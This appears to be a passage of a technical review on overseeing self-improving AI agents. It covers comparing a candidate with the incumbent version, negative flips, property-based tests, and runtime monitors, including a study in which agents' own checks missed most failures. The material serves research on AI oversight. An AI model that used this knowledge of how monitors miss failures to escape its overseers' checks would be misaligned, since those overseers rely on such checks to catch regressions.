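In one test of legal knowledge, a vote was less reliable than a single good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. The average correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

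Two successive versions of a self-improving agent usually have much more in common than two models from different companies. They may use the same language model, the same stored lessons and most of the same code, so they are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

### The incumbent as the reference

An overseer of a self-improving agent can always use the current version as a reference for checking the new one. Companies already do this with ordinary software. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes how Google runs two versions of a program on the same input to supplement traditional tests.

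If the candidate gives the same answer as the incumbent, it cannot have become worse on that input, even if both are wrong. McKeeman objected that knowing a result hasn't changed serves no purpose unless the result is known to be correct. That is true for someone checking whether a program is correct, since agreement is weak evidence of that, but an overseer looking for regressions only needs to know whether the candidate has become worse.

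Disagreement between two versions is harder to interpret, because any improvement also makes the new version behave differently from the old one. The Breakout player, for example, got better by sometimes aiming the paddle to one side.

Scoring a candidate by how often it agrees with the incumbent would penalize it for correcting the incumbent's mistakes. Suppose the incumbent is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. A candidate that copied it would score 100%, while one that was always right would score only 80%. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of bias when they used one language model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the mistakes they shared, and underrated more accurate models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

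When an agent acts over many steps, the overseer also has to decide what to compare. Once two versions choose different actions, they face different situations, so their later actions no longer respond to the same input. The overseer can compare how the runs end, or save a situation and start both versions from it. If the agent or its environment behaves randomly, even two runs of the same version may differ, so the overseer needs repeated runs and a statistical comparison.

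### Twelve disagreements in 100 tasks

Suppose the incumbent and the candidate each attempt the same 100 tasks, each answer is simply right or wrong, and the two versions give different answers on 12 tasks. On the other 88, they are either both right or both wrong, so those tasks cannot change the difference in accuracy. If the candidate is right and the incumbent wrong on g of the 12 tasks, and the reverse holds on l of them, then

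change in accuracy = (g − l) / 100.

Since g + l cannot exceed 12, the overseer knows before anyone judges an answer that accuracy has changed by at most 12 percentage points.

To find out whether accuracy rose or fell, someone has to judge only the 12 tasks on which the two versions gave different answers. Suppose a judge finds that the candidate is right on seven, the incumbent on three and neither on two. The candidate's accuracy is then 4 percentage points higher than the incumbent's. But the overseer still doesn't know what that accuracy is. It could be anywhere from 7%, if all 88 shared answers are wrong, to 95%, if they are all right.

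*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes a system that saves work by asking people to label only the examples on which the old and new models differ. In the paper's example, a team that updates its model every day would label 2,188 examples for each update instead of 67,000 in advance. At five seconds each, that takes about three hours a day.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) extends the argument to errors that differ in severity. If the models disagree on a share ρ of inputs and no answer can have a loss greater than B, the average loss can change by at most ρB. For example, if a bank's two models disagree on 1% of applications and a wrong decision can cost up to $5,000, the average cost per application can rise by at most $50. The paper also reports that old and new models agree on 80% to 99.9% of inputs in realistic updates.

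The share of tasks on which two versions give different answers limits how much accuracy can have changed, but only if identical answers receive identical scores. That condition fails if the score also depends on the model's confidence, or if a judge might rate the same answer differently on two occasions. The limit is also of little use when an agent has changed its whole strategy. If the versions disagree on 70 of 100 tasks, accuracy could have risen or fallen by up to 70 points.

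Small changes can add up over many rounds. If each of five replacements differs from the version before it on 12 tasks, the latest version may differ from the first on as many as 60. An overseer who keeps the first version can compare the two directly and may find far fewer differences.

The bound also does not determine who should judge the disagreements. A language model similar to the agent may make the same mistakes, so a person or an outside record is safer. The bank will eventually have repayment records for the disputed loans that the incumbent approved, but not for those it refused.

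### Negative flips

In the example with 12 disagreements, the candidate gains 4 points overall but fails three tasks that the incumbent got right. Researchers call these three cases negative flips and the seven improvements positive flips. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the two counts, so an update with 40 positive and 36 negative flips would also show a gain of 4 points.

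The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. If the old model was right on 60 of the 100 tasks and the new model gets three of those 60 wrong, the rate is 5%.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for negative flips in updates of small open-weight language models. One question was how much a teacher earns in a week from five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, if each class has 15 students who each pay $15. The old version of Qwen correctly answered $7,425. The new version answered $2,925, which is the income from Saturday and only one weekday.

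On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, each of the five updates in the main comparison caused 10 to 17 negative flips. The old models had solved 43 to 125 tasks, so after every update, the new model failed at least 8% of the tasks the old one had solved. Each model had only one attempt per task, so these counts don't show how often a second attempt would have succeeded.

Sheng and Lu also tested whether signals available at the time of use could predict a negative flip. These signals included the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of how far the model had changed helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. No signal was best for all tasks or all updates, and combining several measures of change rarely improved on the best one.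 An overseer therefore can't assume that a larger change in behavior is more likely to be for the worse.

Counting negative flips requires labels to show that the old answer was right and the new one wrong. Without labels, the number of disagreements gives only an upper limit on negative flips, which is 12 in the example above.

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that train the new model partly to imitate the old one, combine several models, or keep the old model available and choose between the two answers case by case. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses image classifiers, where negative flips are most likely when developers add new categories. Even an image that the old model classified correctly and confidently can flip if the boundary between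 categories shifts slightly.

A developer who has labels can prevent negative flips by protecting the incumbent's correct answers while letting the wrong ones change. Without labels, forcing a candidate to imitate the incumbent would also preserve the incumbent's mistakes.

### Testing a policy against its own earlier versions

Training a policy usually produces many intermediate versions, which developers can easily save. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) uses these versions to find faults in the one a developer has chosen. The paper deals with classical planning, where every action has a known cost.

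As before, c(s) is the cost of the policy's own plan from state s, and h\*(s) is the lowest possible cost. If c′(s) is the cost of a saved version's plan, then whenever c′(s) < c(s),

h\*(s) ≤ c′(s) < c(s),

and the chosen policy is at fault in s. If the chosen policy never reaches the goal, its cost counts as infinite, and any saved version that does reach the goal proves the fault.

A saved version can also expose a fault even if it does no better from the start. Suppose a warehouse robot takes 8 steps to reach an aisle and another 12 to finish its delivery, 20 in total. If a saved version can finish from the aisle in 9 steps, a 17-step plan exists, so the robot was already at fault at the start. This holds even if the saved version would never have reached the aisle on its own. Sievers and colleagues store the best known result from each state, which lets them combine parts of plans from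 several versions.

They tested this on ten planning domains, with 20 saved versions available and five tried on each test state. The table sets this method beside the best earlier one, which compares related states and also searches for better plans. The figures are the share of test states in which each method proved a fault, given separately for states from which the chosen policy reached the goal and those from which it did not.

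| Domain | Policy reached the goal? | Test states | Best earlier method | Saved versions | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | No | 65 | 96.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Satellite | Yes | 3,700 | 47.0% | 36.1% | 50.9% |
| Sokoban | No | 3,076 | 73.2% | 6.1% | 73.2% |
| Sokoban | Yes | 600 | 28.5% | 5.3% | 28.5% |
| Blocksworld | No | 675 | 48.1% | 35.4% | 75.0% |
| Blocksworld | Yes | 3,983 | 33.4% | 68.5% | 77.4% |

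In Satellite, where the task is to schedule observations from space, the saved versions exposed a fault in every state from which the chosen policy failed, though there were only 65 such states. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, they exposed very few faults, probably because they failed on the same puzzles as the chosen policy. The chosen policy solved 7 of 43 Sokoban tasks, and adding nine saved versions raised the total only to 8. In Satellite, the chosen policy solved 58 of 60 tasks, and one saved version was enough to solve the other two.

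Combining the methods helped most in Blocksworld, where the task is to stack blocks in a given order. The combination proved faults in 75% of the states where the chosen policy failed, well above either method alone. It can use a low cost found by either method as a starting point for the other.

A saved version can expose a fault in the chosen policy in one state without being better overall. In these experiments, the chosen policy had performed best on a separate set of tests. An earlier version can still be better in some situations, so an overseer has a reason to keep old versions after replacing them.

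These comparisons show which version did better because the plan costs are known. For the loan agent, comparison with an old version could only identify applications that deserve another look. In Breakout, the game's score could replace plan cost. An overseer could start an old player and a new one from the same saved position with the same random seed, and count the points each then scores.

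## What can general rules and runtime checks catch?

A shop that lets an AI agent take orders can use rules to check some of the agent's work without an older version to compare it with. For example, the agent must never refund more than the customer paid, whatever the customer asks for. Before releasing the agent, testers can look for situations in which it breaks such a rule, and a program can keep checking the rule while the agent works.

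### How property-based testing works

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduces a tool for testing Haskell programs. The programmer states a property, a rule that the program should obey for every valid input, and the tool tests it on many random inputs. Hypothesis is a later, similar tool for Python.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, define the claim under test as follows. For every input x,

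pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)).

Here f(x) is the program's output, pre(x) means that the program is supposed to accept x, and P is the property. A generator draws the inputs, and the test checks P on each one. Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default. Metamorphic relations are one kind of property, and testers can also check them on generated inputs.

Suppose the program sorts a list of numbers, and the property is that the output must be in ascending order. A program that loses some of the numbers would still pass, so the test should also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example of a sorting program that drops repeated numbers. Randomly generated lists will soon include one with a repeat, such as [14, −3, 8, 14, 60]. Hypothesis then shrinks the failing input by trying simpler lists and keeping the ones that still fail, until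 it reaches something like [0, 0], which makes the cause much easier to see.

Some faults appear only after several actions. A stateful test generates a sequence of actions and checks the property after each one. Shrinking a failing sequence means removing actions as well as simplifying them.

### An agent that books and cancels orders

In this invented example, a shop starts with 10 lamps at $20 each, and an agent books and cancels orders. The shop holds each customer's money until delivery. Let s be the number of lamps in stock, o the number in open orders and m the money held. As long as the shop has delivered nothing, two equations must hold after every action:

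s + o = 10 and m = 20 × o.

A tester can check both without knowing what customers will ask for or how the agent should answer them. Suppose the generator finds a sequence of 12 actions that breaks the rule, and the tool shrinks it to three:

| Action | Lamps in stock | Lamps on order | Money held | Do both equations hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | $0 | Yes |
| Book one lamp | 9 | 1 | $20 | Yes |
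| Cancel the order | 10 | 0 | $0 | Yes |
| Cancel the same order again | 11 | 0 | −$20 | No |

The agent has refunded the customer twice and added a lamp that doesn't exist. Separate tests of one booking and one cancellation would have passed.

The test found this fault only because the generator allowed a second cancellation. A tester who assumed that customers cancel only open orders might have excluded that case. Shrinking can also go wrong if the agent uses a language model and may respond differently to the same requests. A shorter sequence might pass by luck, so the tester should run it several times before concluding that it is harmless.

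The rule that stock and money must balance misses many errors. If a customer asks for two lamps and the agent books and charges for three, stock and money still balance. They also balance if the agent refuses every order.

### Rules from the code and rules from a specification

The hard part of this method has always been finding good properties. Language models can now propose them, but their proposals must be based on some information about correct behavior.

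Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that reads a Python package, proposes properties, writes and runs Hypothesis tests, and reconsiders each failure before reporting a bug. They told it to test only properties supported by the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it, so that it wouldn't invent rules. The agent found, for instance, that NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that has no negative values, and NumPy's developers accepted a fix.

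The drawback of this precaution is that the code helps set the standard it is judged by. Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, point out that a program that consistently applies a wrong rule will pass every test based on that rule. They compared two testing agents, both using Claude Opus 5, on 25 applications that coding agents had built from written product requirements. One was adapted from Maaz and colleagues' agent and saw only the code. The other had to write its first properties from the requirements before opening the code. It could then add more properties and use the code to look for inputs that might violate the first ones.

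A chat application shows why the source matters. Its requirements allowed a member with the right permission to remove anyone who did not outrank them. The code applied this rule in two places, once to decide whether to show a "remove" button and once to carry out the removal. When two members had equal rank, the application correctly allowed the removal but hid the button. Both testing agents found the mismatch. The agent with the requirements proposed fixing the button, while the agent that had seen only the code proposed changing the removal to match it.

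Under the requirements for a photo-sharing application, following a public account takes effect immediately. The testing agent tried this with six different histories between two accounts. In one, a user had asked to follow a private account that later became public, and the user's new attempt to follow it stayed pending. The fault was not apparent from the code, and only the agent that started from the requirements found it.

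The two agents found 169 distinct candidate bugs, 70 of them in common. The agent with the requirements found 56 that the other missed, and the agent working from the code without them found 43 that the first missed. The difference in totals, 126 against 113, could easily be chance. The kinds of bug differed more clearly. About half of the bugs found only from the code involved malformed or oversized inputs, compared with 16% of those found only with the requirements. Bugs in the second group more often concerned wrong results or records left in the wrong state.

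In a stricter comparison, each agent had to take all its properties from either the requirements or the code. The requirements led to 78 candidate bugs and the code to 117, with 37 in common. A specification therefore doesn't always lead to more candidate bugs, but it can contradict code that is consistent with itself. Shukla and colleagues expect their method to work less well when the specification is thin or outdated. An agent that learns by trial and error may have little more than a goal and a few requirements.

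### How many of the reported bugs are real?

What general rules and runtime checks can catch depends heavily on how much checking happens between a failing test and a bug report. Naziri and colleagues ran Maaz and colleagues' agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs in five domains: deep-learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers and the engines that run language models. They sampled 30 distinct failures from the agent's finished tests, and only 9 were real faults. The sample is small, so the true share of real faults could plausibly be from 17% to 48%.

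In the larger bug search, a language model discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers then reviewed and reproduced every remaining bug before reporting it. Developers confirmed 109 of the 180 reports, rejected 3 and had not yet decided on 68. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new, and other people had already reported the other 44, but too recently for those reports to be in the model's training data.

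Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or similar errors. The rest were wrong results, which a test can catch only if it specifies something about the correct result. For example, a program that lists when scheduled jobs will run wrongly included midnight on Monday in a schedule for every second day of the week starting on Sunday. In a sample of the agent's tests, 78% of the properties came from documentation and 14% from code.

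In their original trial, Maaz and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1, which is now outdated, to check 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 reports. Two of the researchers read 50 reports, chosen at random after a model had removed the lowest-rated fifth. They judged 56% valid bugs and 32% worth sending to developers. Of the 21 reports with the highest possible rating, 18 were valid. One false report came from the reasonable rule that Easter must fall on a Sunday. A date library gave other days for some years in the Julian calendar, and its developers explained that this was intended.

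Shukla and colleagues' false-alarm rates look much lower. The agent with the requirements produced 204 failing tests, and a reviewer linked all but 11 of them to a bug. The agent without the requirements produced 193, and the reviewer linked all but 7. But the reviewer, like the agents, was Claude Opus 5, so it may have misread the applications in the same way. Two of the researchers checked 25 of the candidate bugs and judged all of them genuine, though they were unsure whether four mattered in practice.

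When a candidate fails a model-written test, the overseer can first run the same test on the incumbent. If the incumbent fails on the same input, the failure isn't evidence of a regression, whether or not the test's rule is correct. If only the candidate fails, someone still has to check the rule.

### Bugs that the generated inputs never reach

Jing and colleagues used 365 planted bugs in 40 Python libraries to measure how many bugs agents' tests miss, which a count of reported bugs doesn't show. The agents had the libraries' documentation as their specification. A bug counted as found only if a test failed with the bug present and passed with it removed, so an agent could not score by writing tests that always fail.

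When told to write property-based tests, the models found between 42% and 83% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81%, but only 39% when asked just for a test that fails. With that simpler request, it usually stopped after exposing one bug. Telling it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation closed the gap. An overseer who asks an agent to test itself therefore has to specify how thorough it should be. A short list of faults may only mean that the agent stopped early.

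Bugs that required a sequence of calls or a comparison between runs were the hardest to find. The eight models in the original comparison found an average of 51% of them, compared with 66% of the easiest bugs. In a sample of failed attempts at property-based tests, 62% failed because the agent had discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug or had drawn values from the wrong range. A tester who rules out a second cancellation in the lamp shop makes the same mistake.

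These recall figures may be somewhat high, because Shukla and colleagues found that some of the benchmark's documentation revealed the properties, or even the bugs. They rewrote the documentation and ran their two agents with Claude Opus 5, and the agents reached 88% and 85% recall.

Some rules are hard to test even when the documentation is clear. Naziri and colleagues describe a scheduling program that reads each line of a file as either a setting or a job, but doesn't report which. The testing agent used the fact that the program accepts at most 1,000 settings. It wrote 1,000 of them, added the line in question and checked whether the program reported an error, which would mean it had read the line as a setting. Without information about the limit, the agent would have had no way to check whether the program followed its manual.

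### Checks that keep running after release

Tests run before release cover only the conditions the tester set up. A runtime check is code that applies a rule while a program is in use, and a monitor uses the results to raise an alarm. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, published in November 2026, Cao, Deng and Kersting studied whether agents that improve a program also write runtime checks that detect when it stops working.

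Each agent wrote a program for a task and revised it over repeated trials. It chose which new versions to keep based on their task performance, and nothing in the process rewarded good checks. The finished program ran without the agent. If an alarm went off, the agent would be called back to repair the program.

The study covered five domains. Two are Atari games: Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers, and Kangaroo, in which a kangaroo climbs through levels. A third, Craftax, is a survival game. In service autoscaling, the program adds and removes servers as demand changes. In AppWorld, it compiles a daily report from simulated payment, music and email apps. The main results come from programs written by Codex, and parts of the study were repeated with six other models.

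The researchers then froze each program and changed its environment. In one version of Seaquest, divers near the submarine swam away from it. In autoscaling, new servers took 15 minutes to start instead of three. In AppWorld, the payments app swapped the sender and receiver in its lists. Separate Codex sessions wrote all but nine of the changes without seeing the programs under test. The researchers kept a change only if they had evidence that the task was still possible.

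If J₀ is a program's average score in the original environment and J₁ its score after the change, the program counted as failing when

J₁ < ½ J₀.

Each program ran for ten episodes, which were games or simulated days. A detector missed a failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of them.

The researchers compared the program's own checks with three outside detectors. The outcome rule raises an alarm when a program's successes, such as rescued divers, fall below half of their average in 20 normal runs. The general monitor learns the usual range of many statistics from the same runs, such as how often each kind of object moves or disappears, and raises an alarm when one leaves its range. The third detector is a monitor that the agent wrote on request after finishing its program. Across all 40 Seaquest programs, this monitor missed 25% of the failures and raised an alarm in 8% of cases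 where a change left the program working.

The table compares the other two detectors with the programs' own checks, using only Codex programs that had them. A needless alarm is one raised after a change that left the program working.

| Domain | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor | Needless alarms: own checks | Needless alarms: outcome rule | Needless alarms: general monitor |
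|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% | 23% | 11% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% | 8% | 0% | 58% |
| Service autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% | 0% | not available | 40% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 32% | 7% | 100% |

When a program could detect its own successes, a one-line outcome rule usually did far better than the checks the agent had written. Craftax was the exception, but it had only eight failures. AppWorld programs could not detect whether their reports were correct, so the rule had no outcomes to measure.

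In three of the domains, the general monitor caught most failures and rarely raised an alarm when nothing had changed. But it reacted to almost any change, harmful or not. In Craftax it raised alarms on 68% of unchanged days, which made it useless there.

The exact miss rates are uncertain because a few changes caused most of the failures. In Seaquest, five of the 25 changes accounted for 187 of the 295 failures across all the programs, including those without checks. After allowing for this, the researchers could be confident that the checks missed more than half of the failures in AppWorld, but not elsewhere. These failures came from changing the environment around a fixed program, so the study doesn't measure how well the same checks would detect a worse candidate in an unchanged environment, or what happens when the candidate includes its own rewritten checks.

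### Why the checks stayed silent

One Codex program for Seaquest checked that reaching a diver added one to the number of divers on board. When the divers began to swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never applied. Rescues fell from an average of 3.6 per game to zero, but the check raised no alarm in ten games. The general monitor raised an alarm in all ten, because the number of divers on board was no longer changing at its usual rate.

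The check had the form "if the submarine reaches a diver, then the count goes up". A rule of this form cannot be broken if its condition is never met. Most of the agents' checks covered how individual parts of the game or service worked, which could keep working even when the task failed.

To test this explanation, Cao, Deng and Kersting kept the programs the same and added statistics to their checks. Adding statistics known to respond to the change in question cut the misses in Seaquest from 52% to 4%, while adding the same number of unrelated statistics left them at 50%. Randomly chosen statistics also worked if there were enough of them, and 32 cut the misses to 4%. The records therefore already contained the evidence, but the original checks didn't measure it.

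Counting how often each check was satisfied and comparing this with normal runs reduced misses, while changing how often a check had to fail before raising an alarm helped little. If a check normally passes dozens of times and suddenly never applies, that is a warning sign. In the best setting, misses fell to 15%, with alarms in 4% of unchanged games. The researchers chose that setting on the same data, but it missed only 11% with new Codex programs for Seaquest.

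When Codex was told to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged games. Ranges learned from a few normal runs were too narrow for the variation in later ones.

### Telling the agent what the checks are for

In the original Seaquest instructions, the researchers asked for checks on whatever the program's rules relied on, but didn't mention that the program would later run alone. They added a paragraph explaining that nobody would be watching and that only a failed check could call the agent back. They also warned that an alarm in an unchanged game would call the agent back needlessly.

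Codex wrote 16 new programs under each set of instructions, and the share of misses in Seaquest fell from 69% to 6% with the new paragraph. All 16 programs written with that paragraph checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit, and none of the others did. Without these progress checks, the programs written with the paragraph would have missed 70%. False alarms rose from 6% to 10% of unchanged games.

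In AppWorld, Codex's programs couldn't check their success directly, so they requested the same information in different ways and compared the answers. For example, a filtered list from an app should match what the program gets by filtering the full list (a metamorphic relation). Codex's misses fell from 95% to 0%, but the programs became about three times as long and produced a correct report on 96% of normal days, down from 100%.

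The results surprised the researchers, who had predicted in writing that Codex would still miss at least 30% of failures in Seaquest and half in AppWorld.

The same paragraph did little for three open models in AppWorld. Qwen3.8-27B's miss rate fell from 94% to 84%, while gemma-4-31B's rose from 86% to 100%. Mistral-Medium-3.5's rose from 51% to 87%, but the 51% is misleadingly low because half of its original programs raised an alarm every day, even when nothing had changed.

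The study doesn't establish why these models failed to benefit. They may have been less able to recognize the failures, and a model that cannot spot a failure in a program's records is unlikely to write a check that catches it. When the researchers showed each model records of its own program and asked whether the service had changed, Codex recognized all 24 failing AppWorld days. Qwen recognized 62%, Mistral 50% and gemma 10%.

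An overseer should therefore explain what the checks are for, which takes only a paragraph, but still test the result, for example by deliberately changing the environment and counting the alarms. Even for Codex, the evidence covers only two domains.

### What a missed failure costs

The researchers also called the agents back after every failure, whether or not an alarm had gone off, and gave them no hint about what had changed. Codex repaired most of the failures that had raised no alarm: 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. Some of these programs had no checks. The repaired Seaquest programs averaged 81% of their original performance, up from 5% before repair.

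To estimate how much output is lost when programs fail to call the agent for repairs, the researchers combined recorded runs into ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before day four. An alarm could trigger only one repair. In the failing Seaquest deployments, programs that never called the agent achieved 35% of their normal output over the ten days. Using the programs' own checks raised this to 46%, and using the general monitor raised it to 81%. With the programs' own checks, even a perfect repairer would have raised output only from 46% to 47%, because the calls often came too early or not at all.

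Part of this gap arises because each deployment allowed only one repair. In 24 of the 61 deployments, the program's own checks used up that repair on a false alarm before anything had changed. If false alarms had not used up the repair, the programs' own checks would have reached 60%.

Needless calls by the general monitor also waste resources. Across all the changed autoscaling deployments, including those in which the program kept working, the general monitor did better than the programs' own checks as long as one repair session used resources worth less than 3.7 days of output. An overseer whose repairs use a lot of resources and who sees frequent harmless changes might prefer the outcome rule where success is visible.

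Better detection also helps little if the agent can't fix the problem. Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B rarely managed to repair their autoscaling programs, so the general monitor raised their output from 38% to only 46% and 47%, respectively.

### Obeying every rule and doing the job badly

Computer scientists distinguish between safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. "Never refund more than the customer paid" is a safety property, and an agent that does nothing satisfies it. "The submarine eventually rescues a diver" is a liveness property, and no one can prove from a finite record that it was violated, because the rescue might still happen.

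A runtime check for progress needs a deadline, like the time limits in Codex's improved Seaquest programs. A deadline that is too short will raise false alarms during slow but normal periods, while one that is too long can let the agent get much slower before anyone notices.

Suppose three versions of the lamp shop's agent each receive 100 requests that the shop could fill. The first version fills 95, the second 85 and the third none, and all three keep money and stock in balance. A rule that at least 80 requests must lead to an order catches the third version but passes the second. A threshold of 90 would catch both, but the overseer has no reason to choose 90 without knowing how many requests the first version filled, and using that number makes the rule a comparison of scores.

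The outcome rule in Cao, Deng and Kersting's study is similarly coarse. A program whose successes fall by 40% sets off no alarm and doesn't count as failing. That may be acceptable for deciding when to call for repairs, but it would be a very loose standard for deciding whether to replace an incumbent.

Safety rules remain useful for rejecting a high scorer, such as a version that fills 98 orders but sometimes refunds a customer twice.

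The bank could require its loan agent to approve between 30% and 50% of applications. This check would catch an agent that refuses everyone, but an agent that approves 40% and picks the wrong people would pass.

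## How well have these checks found faults in machine-learning systems?

A loan agent may approve the wrong people because the program that trained it has a bug, because it learned a poor rule from the data even though the program works correctly, or because it chose well until an update made it worse. Only the last case is a regression, and a check that is good at finding training bugs may be poor at finding regressions.

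Most experiments have tested for bugs in training code or weaknesses in a trained model. The best evidence about regressions comes from companies' own accounts of updates that went wrong.

### Bugs in the training code

Metamorphic testing of machine learning began with programs that learn to sort examples into categories. A tester often knows how a change to the training data should affect the program's predictions. For example, a program that diagnoses a patient by finding the most similar past patients should give the same answer if the tester reorders their records, unless there is a tie.

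Murphy and colleagues sorted such relations into general kinds in 2008, including reordering the examples and adding a constant to every number. Xie and colleagues (2011) used relations to find real faults in Weka, a popular open-source machine-learning toolkit. They also planted faults and found that cross-validation, which measures accuracy on examples held back from training, was not enough to expose them, because a faulty program can still predict fairly well.

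Dwarakanath and colleagues (2018) planted bugs in two image classifiers and caught 71% of them with a set of relations. One relation was that reordering the color channels in every training and test image should make little difference to the results.

When a relation changes the training data, the tester has to retrain the model for each test. Retraining takes moments for a small Weka classifier but is rarely practical for a large language model, so later studies have mostly tested the trained model.

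### 36 relations and three language models

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 relations for language tasks from 44 papers. It implements 36 of them in LLMorph, a tool that alters a text, gives both versions to a model and compares the answers.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o was told that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, then asked which geological features glaciers form. The sentence doesn't answer that question, and GPT-4o correctly replied "unknown". After LLMorph added extra spaces to the text, GPT-4o replied "cirque". Extra spaces should not change the answer, so one of the replies must be wrong.

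The main experiment tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all far behind today's models. The three models answered questions about a passage, decided whether one sentence follows from another, rated how positive a text is, and identified how two things in a text are related. The researchers sampled 1,000 inputs for each task and made 561,267 comparisons. The models violated the relation being tested in 18% of the comparisons, but the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

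The inputs were labelled with the right answers, so the researchers could also measure how often a model's answer to the original input was wrong. The last column below gives the share of those wrong answers that came with a violation, calculated from the researchers' rounded figures.

| Task | Comparisons that violated the relation | Original answer wrong | Wrong original answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
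| Questions about a passage | 12% | 24% | 13% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 17% | 29% | 21% |
| How positive is a text? | 25% | 18% | 28% |
| Relation between two things | 32% | 87% | 34% |

Applied one at a time, the relations missed about two thirds or more of the wrong answers in every task. Like the sine program that flips every sign, a model that gets the original question wrong often makes the same mistake on the altered one. But an overseer who applies many relations to the same question has more chances to expose a mistake.

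The 87% in the last row is not a believable error rate, because a model could give a correct answer that didn't match the label. The dataset allows several relations between the same two things, and the researchers picked one at random as the label.

In about 11% of all comparisons, the original answer was right but the model still violated the relation. Cho and colleagues count these as faults that labeled data missed, which is a little generous because some are false alarms. Also, if an alteration keeps a question's meaning, the original label still applies, so a tester with labels could have reused it to find the same fault. The extra faults come from trying new inputs, and the relation becomes necessary when there are no labels to reuse.

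### Why four in ten alarms were false

Three of the researchers read a sample of the violations and judged 62% to be real faults. They give the sample size as 937 in one place and 967 in another. They drew three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that seldom failed counted as much as one that failed often. The share of real faults among all the violations could therefore be higher or lower than 62%. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

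The most common cause of false alarms was a bad alteration. One relation holds that a misspelled word should not change the answer, but the program turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a model could reasonably fail to understand. Other alterations were too small. If the program is supposed to change the meaning of a text but barely changes it, a model that gives the same answer will look wrong even if it is right.

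Comparing answers also caused false alarms. LLMorph used a small language model to check whether two answers meant the same thing, but the model sometimes failed to match "unknown" with another phrase that meant the same. In the task about relations, two different answers could both be right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

Only one violation in the sample came from a relation that made no sense for the input. The relations were nearly always reasonable, and the problems came from the programs that applied them. An overseer who approves a list of relations therefore still has to read some of the altered inputs.

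Repeating a test doesn't reliably remove false alarms. The researchers reran all 99,099 failed comparisons nine more times, and 28% failed every time. In the hand-checked sample, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed all ten times. Among false alarms caused by a bad alteration, 46% did, because each rerun used the same garbled question.

### Would a rise in violations reveal a worse version?

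Cho and colleagues suggest running LLMorph after every change to a model or its prompts, and treating a significant rise in the violation rate as a sign that performance has dropped. They didn't test this, but their results for the three models give some idea of how it might work.

GPT-4 had the lowest rates on both measures, violating relations in 14% of comparisons and getting 26% of the original answers wrong. Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 both got 36% of the original answers wrong, but Llama violated relations in 18% of comparisons and Hermes in 21%. With nearly 190,000 comparisons for each model, that difference is far too large to be chance. If Hermes had been an update to Llama, the higher violation rate would have triggered the alarm even though accuracy on the original inputs hadn't changed. Hermes may have been less reliable on altered inputs, which would matter to some users, but the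 overseer would have needed labels or a careful reading of the failures to find out what had become worse.

### Nineteen problems in different words

In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of a problem affects agents' multi-step reasoning. They gave seven models 19 problems from subjects such as physics, economics and statistics. Each problem came in eight forms, including the original, a paraphrase, a version with the facts reordered, and versions set in an exam or a business.

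The researchers scored each solution by how similar its text was to a reference solution. They called a response stable if its score differed by less than 0.05 from the score on the original problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the highest share of stable responses, at 79.6%, and gpt-oss-20b had the lowest, at 27.0%.

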